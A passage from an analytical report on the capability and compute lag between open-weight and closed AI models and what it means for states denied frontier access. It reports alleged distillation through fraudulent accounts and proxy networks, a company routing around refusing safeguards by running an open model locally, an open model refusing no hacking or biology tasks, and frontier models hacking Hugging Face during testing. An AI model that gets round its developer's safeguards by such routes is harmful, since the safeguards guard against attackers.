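| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | July 2024 | 38 | Confident | 129 |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | December 2024 | 3.3 | Confident | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | January 2025 | 3.5 | Confident | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | closed | February 2025 | 380 | Likely | 138 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
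| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | April 2026 | 9.7 | Likely | – |

V4 Pro had no ECI score at the time, but CAISI found it about as good as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier and took about seven times the compute. Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's compute is little better than a guess, but even a third of it would be more than twice V4 Pro's total. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 have ECI scores within a point of each other, well inside the margin of error. Grok 4 came out less than seven months earlier and, if Epoch's estimate is right, took 86 times the compute.

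Training compute varies almost as much among closed models. GPT-4.5 used nearly six times as much as GPT-5 and scored 12 points lower. Low compute therefore doesn't by itself mean a weak model, and comparing open models with Grok 4 will make their developers look more efficient than comparing them with GPT-5. Epoch has no compute figure for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders can't compare V4 Pro's compute with that of closed models released around the same time.

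The V4 Pro estimate, at least, is easy to check. Training on one token takes about six operations for each parameter used, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. According to *DeepSeek V4*, the company's technical report, the model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 32 trillion gives 9.4 × 10^24 operations, close to Epoch's 9.7 × 10^24.

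The compute lag used to be much shorter. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was trained with nearly twice the compute of GPT-4, then 16 months old. Epoch's October 2025 study found that an open-weight model matched GPT-4's ability after about 14 months, so the lags in compute and ability were then about the same length. They diverged with DeepSeek's V3, which came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored 4 points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. V4 Pro, released sixteen months after V3, still used only a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

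Moonshot has not published Kimi K3's training compute. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on K3's technical report, notes that the company left out the number and type of chips, the total training tokens and the hours of chip time. It does give the number of parameters K3 uses at a time, about 104 billion. If K3 trained on the same 32 trillion tokens as V4 Pro, it took about 20 × 10^24 operations, roughly as many as GPT-4. The true token count could easily be half or double that, so this is only a rough guess. If it is right, the largest open-weight model of July 2026 reached GPT-4's compute 40 months after GPT-4's release.

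Even the hardware used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 is in dispute. Wallstreetcn's article assumes that Moonshot had thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but no large installation of the newer Blackwell systems. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026), *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. If that's right, K3's compute could be well above what Wallstreetcn's assumption implies.

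### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose that a closed model took *R* times the compute of its open rival, and that the compute needed to reach any given level of ability falls *k*-fold every year. A developer with 1/*R* of the compute can then match the closed model after

ln *R* / ln *k* years.

V4 Pro took about a seventh of GPT-5's compute and came out 260 days later. If the two are equally good, *k* is about 15. One pair of models can't establish that number, and the figure for one of them is speculative, but other estimates are in the same region. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for 60. A commenter there thought 16 to 26 was reasonable, perhaps slightly high, for the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. The commenter thought underlying progress was slower than that, but faster than threefold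 a year. For a sevenfold compute gap, the lag is 21 months if *k* is 3, under nine months if it is 15, and under six months if it is 60.

The same formula gives the compute lag, but with a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a sevenfold gap is 1.2 years of growth, and the fiftyfold gap between V4 Pro and Grok 4 is nearly two and a half years. Waiting for an ability to require less compute is much quicker than waiting until you can use as much compute as the leader did.

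The formula also implies that open developers can stay a fixed number of months behind without catching up in compute, because the lag stays the same if *R* and *k* do. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho makes roughly this argument in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, but Ho tentatively guesses that the gap in companies' total compute hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap in ability hasn't either.

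The answer then depends on why *k* is so large for the followers. Ho considers three possible reasons: they invent better methods, they copy the leaders' methods, or they train on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each, Ho asks whether it helps developers with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

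### Better methods

Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, which splits most of the model into many smaller networks, or "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. A conventional model of the same total size would use all of them, so it would take about 33 times the compute to train on the same text. It would also be a better model, so some of the saving comes with a loss of quality. K3 has the same kind of design and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

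Chinese developers have also improved the training procedure. The usual algorithm for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of text is AdamW. Moonshot trained its K2 model with a newer one, Muon, and reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that Muon gives substantially better results with the same compute, model size and data. DeepSeek then used Muon for V4. K2 had borrowed DeepSeek V3's way of handling attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the ones before it. Because these companies publish their methods, each benefits from the others' experiments.

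Moonshot reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from each unit of compute as K2 did. That figure combines the effects of a new architecture, a different mix of data and changes to the training recipe. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one of the design changes let a model match a standard one with 20% less training compute, so the total must come from several modest savings multiplied together.

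R1 is the most striking example. DeepSeek built it by training V3 to reason, which took about 6% more compute, and R1 scored 7 points higher than V3 on the ECI. Non-reasoning models would have needed more than a year to improve that much. But OpenAI had invented reasoning models and released one four months before R1.

Ho doubts that followers invent faster than leaders. A shortage of chips may push a company to try riskier ideas that use less compute, and a failed experiment wastes less when the runs are small. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ones, such as the transformer design behind all these models, help more at larger scale. The leading American companies also pay young researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google made most of the key inventions.

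Ho is probably right about the biggest inventions. The many smaller ones are harder to judge because the closed companies don't publish theirs. Closed developers can read DeepSeek's papers and adopt whatever works, so an open-weight developer's discoveries can't give it a lasting advantage in efficiency unless it keeps them secret.

### Following a known path

A company that builds the first model of its kind has to try many things that fail. Epoch AI notes that if most of the compute goes to such exploration, a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

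Knowing that something is possible can be enough to start reproducing it. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only its general outline built a program that came fairly close. Theirs scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Researchers also take what they know to new employers, and they gossip. Ho had heard a rumor that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement.

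Chinese companies can also take a shortcut by building on each other's work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other companies do the later training themselves once they can get the right data. Borrowing between DeepSeek and Moonshot fits this account, although Moonshot built its own base models rather than just retraining DeepSeek's.

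AI companies that follow the leaders still spend most of their research compute on experiments, not on the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final runs took 22.6% of the total at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Followers may therefore explore somewhat less, but if copying let them skip the experiments, final runs would take most of their compute.

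Ho adds that even a follower who understood a closed model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a copy, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Leaders can also copy followers and hire away their staff.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The term originally meant training on the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each word, which outside customers usually can't see. If the stronger model belongs to somebody else, the developer benefits from compute that it didn't pay for and that doesn't count towards its own total. This is the only one of Ho's three explanations that clearly favours the side with less compute.

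It takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. The results depended on the size of the smaller model, as these scores from Ho's article show:

| Model | Parameters in use | GPQA (science exam) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 71.5% | 97.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 62.1% | 94.3% |
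| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49.1% | 92.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 33.8% | 83.9% |

A distilled model with a twenty-fifth of R1's parameters keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses more than half of it on GPQA. Because MATH alone would exaggerate how far distillation can make up for a shortage of compute, Ho gives more weight to broader evidence, such as Olmo 3. This American open model beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training process. From this Ho guesses that distillation can make a developer several times more efficient across a wide range of skills, but not ten times. Distillation also can't replace the large-scale trial-and-error training that builds reasoning, and a distilled model may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

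American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have done this on a huge scale and against the rules. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in early 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the alleged campaigns as involving millions of exchanges. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. At 10,000 tokens each, the length that Lambert suggested for MiniMax's exchanges, that would be 1.5 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of all the text V4 Pro trained on and several hundred times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

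The US government backs the companies' accusations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House committee on competition with China says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models. CNAS (2026) calls this "adversarial distillation", and the fraud distinguishes it from common practice. Olmo 3's developers also used distillation, and the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for one of its models, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

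Moonshot explains its success differently. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company couldn't simply add compute, and that this "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." In its announcement of K3, Moonshot credits new architecture and better training and data recipes, and neither mentions Claude as a source of data nor denies using it. The company doesn't explain how its "data recipes" improved, and the changes could easily include distillation.

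Some researchers with no stake in Moonshot think the Americans exaggerate the effect of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that a leading model's output is an excellent way to start a new model on reasoning, but argues that it is far from the main cause of Chinese progress and that cutting it off would not slow the Chinese companies much. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Lambert also thought copying could account for only a small part of K3.

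80,000 Hours reports an estimate at the other end from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that China's shortage of compute should put its models about 13 months behind, but that distillation closes roughly half of that gap, leaving them about six and a half months behind. By its estimate, this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These numbers fit together suspiciously well. The United States has about 16 times China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours, and halving a sixteenfold gap on a logarithmic scale leaves a fourfold one. Attributing everything that compute fails to explain to distillation would leave no credit for clever design, published research and good staff. The 13-month estimate is also doubtful because it seems to be based on the assumption that the sixteenfold difference between countries applies to individual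 models, whereas GPT-5 took about seven times as much compute as V4 Pro. At the rate of progress implied by the 13 months, a sevenfold gap means a lag of about nine months before any distillation.

The one attempt to find traces of distillation in a model's abilities concerns K3, which does well on general benchmarks and badly at hacking. The Decoder suggests that heavy training on Claude would explain this, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and so keep those answers out of anyone's training data. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 casts doubt on that explanation. It came within 2 points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's hacking index about four months later, even though American developers' safeguards restrict what ordinary customers can collect on hacking. Either Z.ai got round the safeguards or, more likely, it learned much of this without help. K3's weakness may only mean that Moonshot worked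 on other things.

It seems very likely that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but much less certain that this explains half of how close they are. Ho's "several-fold" is a reasonable upper estimate of the efficiency gain from distillation. At a *k* of 15, a threefold gain is worth about five months, so even a moderate effect would matter a lot to a state that depends on these models.

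### What compute still buys

Compute matters more than the table suggests, or American companies would be wasting enormous sums. A final training run is only one use of compute, and the followers depend on compute that others have already used.

Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China vary, and 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to 1. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which the Japanese bank drew from Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives the United States 75% of the world's leading AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Neither source shows its calculation, and they may well count different chips. China's own chip industry can't close the gap soon. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on very generous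 assumptions about its factories. Chinese developers therefore still rely mostly on American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

Experiments are the largest use of compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, Epoch estimates, which is 35 times the $141 million spent at MiniMax and 23 times the $216 million at Z.ai. The gap in experiments is wider than the gap in final training runs, and compute figures for individual models don't include it. A company that can afford hundreds of failed ideas is more likely to find the next advance like reasoning models, and the others then follow some months later.

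Compute also limits model size. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out that most large open-weight models stayed at around a trillion parameters for about two years, while their developers made progress in the later stages of training. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much data per active parameter as researchers calculated in 2022 would make the best use of training compute. Training this way wastes some compute, but the resulting model is smaller and costs less to run, which suits a company with few chips.

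Serving customers takes chips for as long as people use the model. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it was short of compute. According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, said at the time that good research judgement can make training much cheaper for a small company, but the company may still be unable to afford to run the model for customers.

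A developer without enough chips to serve customers can publish its model's weights, so that other people run the model on their own machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks this shortage is part of the reason China allows the release of such strong models, which would make open weights partly an unintended result of American export controls. A government that downloads K3 has to find its own chips to run it, and Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 of them.

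## Does a lag of months confine a state to second-tier capability?

If an older model can do a task well enough, the lag only delays a state. If the state faces an opponent with a frontier model, it stays behind for as long as the lag lasts. In both cases the state's actual lag is longer than the published one, because published figures mostly compare models running on well-equipped servers, while a state that closed developers refuse to serve has to get a model working on whatever machines it owns.

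### From announcement to service

A state first has to wait for a developer to release a model's weights after announcing it. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, puts the usual wait at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models. Moonshot took 11 days to release the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Raschka's lags already include these waits. American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, if they released weights at all. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, took 96 days for Llama 3.1, and never released the weights of a later model called Behemoth. In August 2026 it announced a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said the weights would follow, but then announced a newer version before those weights had appeared.

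Licences are a smaller obstacle. RedMonk notes that Moonshot gave K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max but released the 27-billion-parameter version under the standard Apache licence. Nobody has settled whether copyright covers weights. A developer could still sue a foreign army's contractors more easily than the army, so a strict licence might lead a state to choose a slightly weaker model with easier terms, such as GLM-5.2, which Forkast says Z.ai released under the permissive MIT licence.

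Hardware adds a longer delay. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, even when stored at little more than half a byte per parameter. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's set-up for serving K3 lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The serving software vLLM calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines if many people use the model at once. Mozilla concludes that most people who hold the weights can't run them.

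Mozilla also worked out what smaller buyers can run. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on a single accelerator scored 40. Those scores are 10 and 23 points below the top score of about 63, which apparently belonged to the closed leader. The best open-weight model of any size was 3 points behind that leader. A state with one server therefore trails by about 3 points because open-weight models lag closed ones, and by another 7 because its hardware can't run the best open-weight model.

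Mozilla's score for a single accelerator looks too low. Qwen 3.8 27B fits on one and scored 52 in August, although benchmarks may overstate its ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That finding is a safer guide to what a very small budget buys.

To see what this means in months, suppose that a state has lost access to closed models and owns one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the server has about 1.1 terabytes. K3 doesn't fit. GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters and takes up about 0.75 terabytes at one byte each, so it does fit, with some room left for the text it is working on. On 1 August 2026, five days after Moonshot published K3's weights, the state's position on Epoch AI's index would have been as follows:

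| Hardware | Best open-weight model it can run | Score | First closed model to score higher | Months since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 accelerators | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 |
| One server | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 8.4 |

A state with only one server falls another three and a half months behind. The Intelligence Index gives shorter lags but a similar difference. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 4.9 months old by then, while scaling01's estimate for K3 implies a lag of about two months. If officials also spend a month testing GLM-5.2 and connecting it to their systems, it goes into service 9.4 months behind on Epoch's index, about twice K3's lag on the day Moonshot announced it.

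Chips may be hard to get at any price, and The National (2025) reported that Iranian buyers were paying three times the global price on grey markets. Skilled staff may also be scarce. UNITED24 Media reported a Sberbank executive as saying that the Russian bank's partners can download its open model but lack specialists to adapt it.

A state can avoid buying hardware by using an open-weight model on someone else's servers. KCSI describes a Russian military intelligence unit that in 2024 relied on a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face. But the host can see the state's requests and cut them off, much as a closed developer can.

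### Tasks with a fixed bar

How much a nine-month delay matters depends on the work. For many government tasks, such as translating routine documents and sorting letters, a model only has to be good enough, and a better one adds little. Once an open-weight model is good enough, the state can download it and keep the ability for good, because nobody can withdraw the file. For these tasks, the lag only delays when the state gets the ability.

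RedMonk applies this reasoning to general usefulness. It argues that closed models crossed an important threshold in November 2025, beginning with Claude Opus, and that what matters is when open-weight models reached the same level. It dates that to April 2026 or about the start of August, depending on what counts as good enough. Open-weight models therefore took five to eight months to catch up to that level.

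Many customers who could buy a frontier model choose something weaker. One investor predicts in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. That is a guess by someone with money at stake, but there is similar evidence from Indonesia. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a Jakarta think tank, says in The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) that Indonesian developers consider Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one".

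The capability a state needs can rise over time, though. A downloaded model contains no information about events after its training, so a state has to supply newer documents. A ministry that sees what its neighbours' models can do may also start to expect more of its own.

In July 2026, an older model was enough for Hugging Face to investigate a cyberattack. AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems, and its security team wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried frontier models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2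 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the passwords in it, stayed on the company's systems.

GLM-5.2 was three to seven months behind the closed frontier when Z.ai released it, but the lag hardly mattered for this job because no better model would do the work. A state that closed developers have refused to serve is in much the same position, although Hugging Face had chips to spare. Still, this is a company's own account, and nobody has compared GLM-5.2's findings with those of an unrestricted frontier model, which might have found more.

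SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a similar result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. On work that closed models refuse by default, a customer with ordinary access to Claude may get less done than one with GLM-5.2.

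### When nobody supplies the instructions

Whether an older model clears the bar also depends on how much help its users give it. Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *NIBench*, tested this on 56 tasks in the analysis of brain scans. Each of 19 models did every task twice, using the same agent software. The first version included a protocol that listed the tools, steps and settings to use. The second version gave the same goal and the same data without the protocol. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

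| | With the protocol | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Weakest closed model | 0.935 | 0.810 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| Weakest open-weight model | 0.497 | 0.125 |

Withholding the protocol lowered the average score of the 11 closed models by 0.09 and that of the eight open-weight models by 0.38. The drop was largest on jobs with several steps, where the three best open-weight models lost 0.61, compared with 0.14 on single operations.

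The test did not include the best open-weight models. The largest of the eight has 122 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GLM-5.2, and the team ran all eight on local machines. The closed group included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the open-weight models were smaller and older. The results are a better guide to what a state with a modest server can expect than to the gap between Kimi K3 and the frontier. The team ran each model only once per version, so small differences mean little.

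In the first column, the best open-weight model with instructions scored higher than the weakest closed model without them. A state with good staff can therefore make up for part of a model's weakness by having an expert write down the procedure, but it needs an expert for every kind of job.

Another model's notes can partly replace the experts. Zhong and colleagues had several models write advice based on their experience with half the tasks, then tested the advice on the other half. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 0.363 on the new tasks with its own notes and 0.452 with notes by Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen 3.6 35B improved from 0.482 to 0.548 with Claude's notes but did not improve with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains are modest, but the notes are plain text that anyone can copy, so a state could use them without access to the model that wrote them.

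### Contests against an opponent with the frontier

In some work, the capability a state needs rises as its opponent's AI improves. If one side's AI looks for weaknesses in a network while the other side's AI defends it, each side's result depends on how good the other's AI is. If a state waits until its model reaches the level it needs today, its opponent will have a better one by then.

Time horizons give a rough size for this disadvantage. If the horizon of the best closed models doubles every *D* months, a state that is always *L* months behind has the horizon that those models had *L* months ago. The opponent's horizon is then longer by a factor of

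2^(*L*/*D*).

Mozilla estimates *D* at 5.5 months for closed models. The table shows what different lags mean when the opponent can complete tasks of ten hours half the time:

| Lag | Opponent's tasks are longer by a factor of | State's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.7 | 5.7 hours |
| 8 months (one server, or CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 2.7 | 3.6 hours |
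| 12 months (a consumer graphics card) | 4.5 | 2.2 hours |

The factor stays the same as models improve, but the difference in hours grows. With a lag of 4.4 months, the state is 4.3 hours behind today and will be 8.5 hours behind after another doubling. When it gets its own ten-hour model, 4.4 months from now, the opponent's will reach more than 17 hours.

A model that can handle tasks 1.7 times as long doesn't make an army or a spy service 1.7 times as strong, however. People can split a ten-hour job into two shorter ones if they know where to split it, and NIBench suggests that such guidance helps weaker models most. But the side with more chips can run more copies of its model at once, so a poor state may be at a larger disadvantage than the difference in task length suggests.

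The factor also applies only if the opponent has a frontier model. If two neighbouring states both rely on open weights and have similar hardware, they can run the same model and neither is behind. Many dependent states' most likely opponents are in that position.

The attackers that got into Hugging Face's systems were frontier models from OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they reached the production database in hours, which would have taken a skilled person weeks. GLM-5.2, an older model, analyzed the logs afterwards well enough to explain the break-in, but the case doesn't show that it could have stopped one.

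### Why ability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both things can happen at once. They start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic, and better algorithms needed less of it. The paper combines the two trends in a function *f* that converts the money a developer invests in training compute, *i*, into the model's performance, *p*:

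*p* = *f*(*i*)

As *f* improves, any given performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. A given sum also buys better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. The leaders benefit from the performance effect too, so they move ahead while others reach the level they have just left.

The paper doesn't commit to a particular *f*, but a simple one shows how the effects can balance. Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

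*p* = *a* ln(*E* × *i*)

Here *E* is efficiency and *a* is a constant. If the leader invests *R* times as much as a follower, its lead is

*a* ln(*E* × *R* × *i*) − *a* ln(*E* × *i*) = *a* ln *R*.

Doubling efficiency halves the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, which helps a state that needs to reach such a level. But it leaves the lead unchanged, so it doesn't help a state close the gap with a rival.

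Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone can use only the models they have trained themselves. That assumption doesn't fit a dependent state, which trains none, but they also discuss developers who publish their weights, which lets others avoid the cost of training. In their terms, the state gets the open-weight developer's performance for the cost of running the model. It trails the frontier by as much as that developer does, plus the time it takes to put the model into service.

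The paper covers both tasks with a performance ceiling and what it calls zero-sum competition, where value comes only from beating someone else. Handwritten digit recognition is an example of the first, since programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Leaders gain almost nothing from further progress on such tasks, so smaller developers catch up. In zero-sum competition, even a small lead can bring a large reward. The paper's examples are share trading, law and entertainment, but espionage and war fit the definition at least as well.

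A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will gradually approach the best ones because each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement. But diminishing returns alone aren't enough. Under the logarithm above, returns diminish because each doubling of investment adds the same amount of performance, yet the lead doesn't shrink. Meek models catch up only if returns fall faster than that, as they do near a performance ceiling.

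The record so far fits the paper better than it fits the brief. Epoch AI's average score gap between open-weight and closed models was 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, so open-weight models haven't caught up with the frontier overall, though they have on some older tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, beat Claude Opus 4.6 at school-competition mathematics but trailed it badly on harder work.

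The lag has stayed fairly steady since early 2025, which suggests that the forces widening the gap and those closing it have roughly cancelled out. Other critics could argue that the leaders should be pulling away. Pilz and colleagues accept that leading companies increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer makes training 10 to 50 times as efficient in large runs, while some smaller design changes save nothing in training. If the best new ideas work only in enormous runs, smaller developers benefit less from them. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample, because it trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on hardware that export controls had limited.

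A lead is also worth less in fields where attacking is easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work in biology, where a better model might not find a cure for a pathogen designed with a weaker one.

A lag of months may not fully confine a state in software either, because fixes take time to reach users. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, published in October, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model only had to be quicker than the update, not better than frontier models. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI has similarly said that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A state that attacks slow-moving targets can therefore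 do a lot with a model several months old, though it will be at more of a disadvantage when defending itself.

### States that already build on open weights

Russia is the best-documented case of a state that relies on other countries' models. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models for government and military use rather than competing at the frontier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that they run such models on their own tightly controlled machines.

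A lag of months doesn't seem to be Russia's main problem. Its military rates its image and sound processing as fairly mature, at 6 to 9 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, but rates text analysis, where language models should help most, at only 1 to 3. CSIS attributes the slow progress on text to immature designs, a shortage of certified software and organisational barriers. A newer model would remove only some of these obstacles.

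Russia's weapons need frontier models even less. CSIS judges that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured drones found enough computing power on board to recognise targets and no parts that would let an operator control the drones. CSIS says the V2U did not require a breakthrough in frontier AI, and that Russia has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. A state that accepts more errors can use a less capable model.

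Russian businesses have made the same choice. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that T-Bank built its models on Qwen, which the bank says saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. On the AI platform of Yandex, Russia's largest search company, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss together processed 42% of the text in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Russia's new AI law lets a "national" model contain foreign parts if their licences are open, the Atlantic Council reports.

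According to Biometric Update, Iranian officials say their national AI platform uses open-source technology and no foreign service, so it would keep running through sanctions and internet shutdowns. The security company Recorded Future (2026) lists domestic repression among Tehran's priorities for AI, along with cyber operations and intelligence. Monitoring citizens is closer to a task of fixed difficulty than to a contest, because most citizens have no frontier model to use against the state. A lag of several months probably protects them very little once an open-weight model can read and sort their messages.

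None of these sources describes a state that dropped a project because the best open-weight model was too old. That is weak evidence that the lag doesn't matter, since governments rarely publicise such failures. OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* describes one failure that leaked, a system that Russia's FSB wanted to build with American companies' AI but that its contractor, Micord, never delivered. Micord was a little-known company in Kazan, so its own limits may have mattered more than the models.

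Governments that closed developers are willing to serve also use open-weight models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's flagship model and a model partly funded by Japan's government are both built on Qwen. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, that used models from the French company Mistral.

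These projects can add far more delay than the open-weight lag does. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, came out in March 2026 and was also partly funded by the national AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. If Rakuten started from the original V3, its base was 15 months old, and V3 was already seven to ten months behind closed models at release. In that case, Rakuten built on a level of general ability that closed models had reached about two years earlier, although its own training may have made up some of the difference, especially in Japanese.

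## How much leverage does the gap leave to a developer that refuses?

A developer that refuses on its own gets little leverage from the gap between open-weight and closed models, because a government it turns away can usually buy from another closed developer. Developers compete for government contracts, so they are unlikely to agree to refuse together, though Washington could require them to.

A refused state can accept the developer's conditions or do without its models, and it will accept only if doing without costs more than the conditions do. Epoch AI's September scores give a rough idea of the cost of doing without. On 1 August 2026 the best closed model was Anthropic's Fable 5, and a refused state's loss depended on who else refused:

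| Who refuses | Best model left | Points lost | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | GPT-5.5 Pro, or something better | 0.8 at most | under 1 |
| Every closed developer, and the state has 64 accelerators | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Every closed developer, and the state has one server | GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | 9 |

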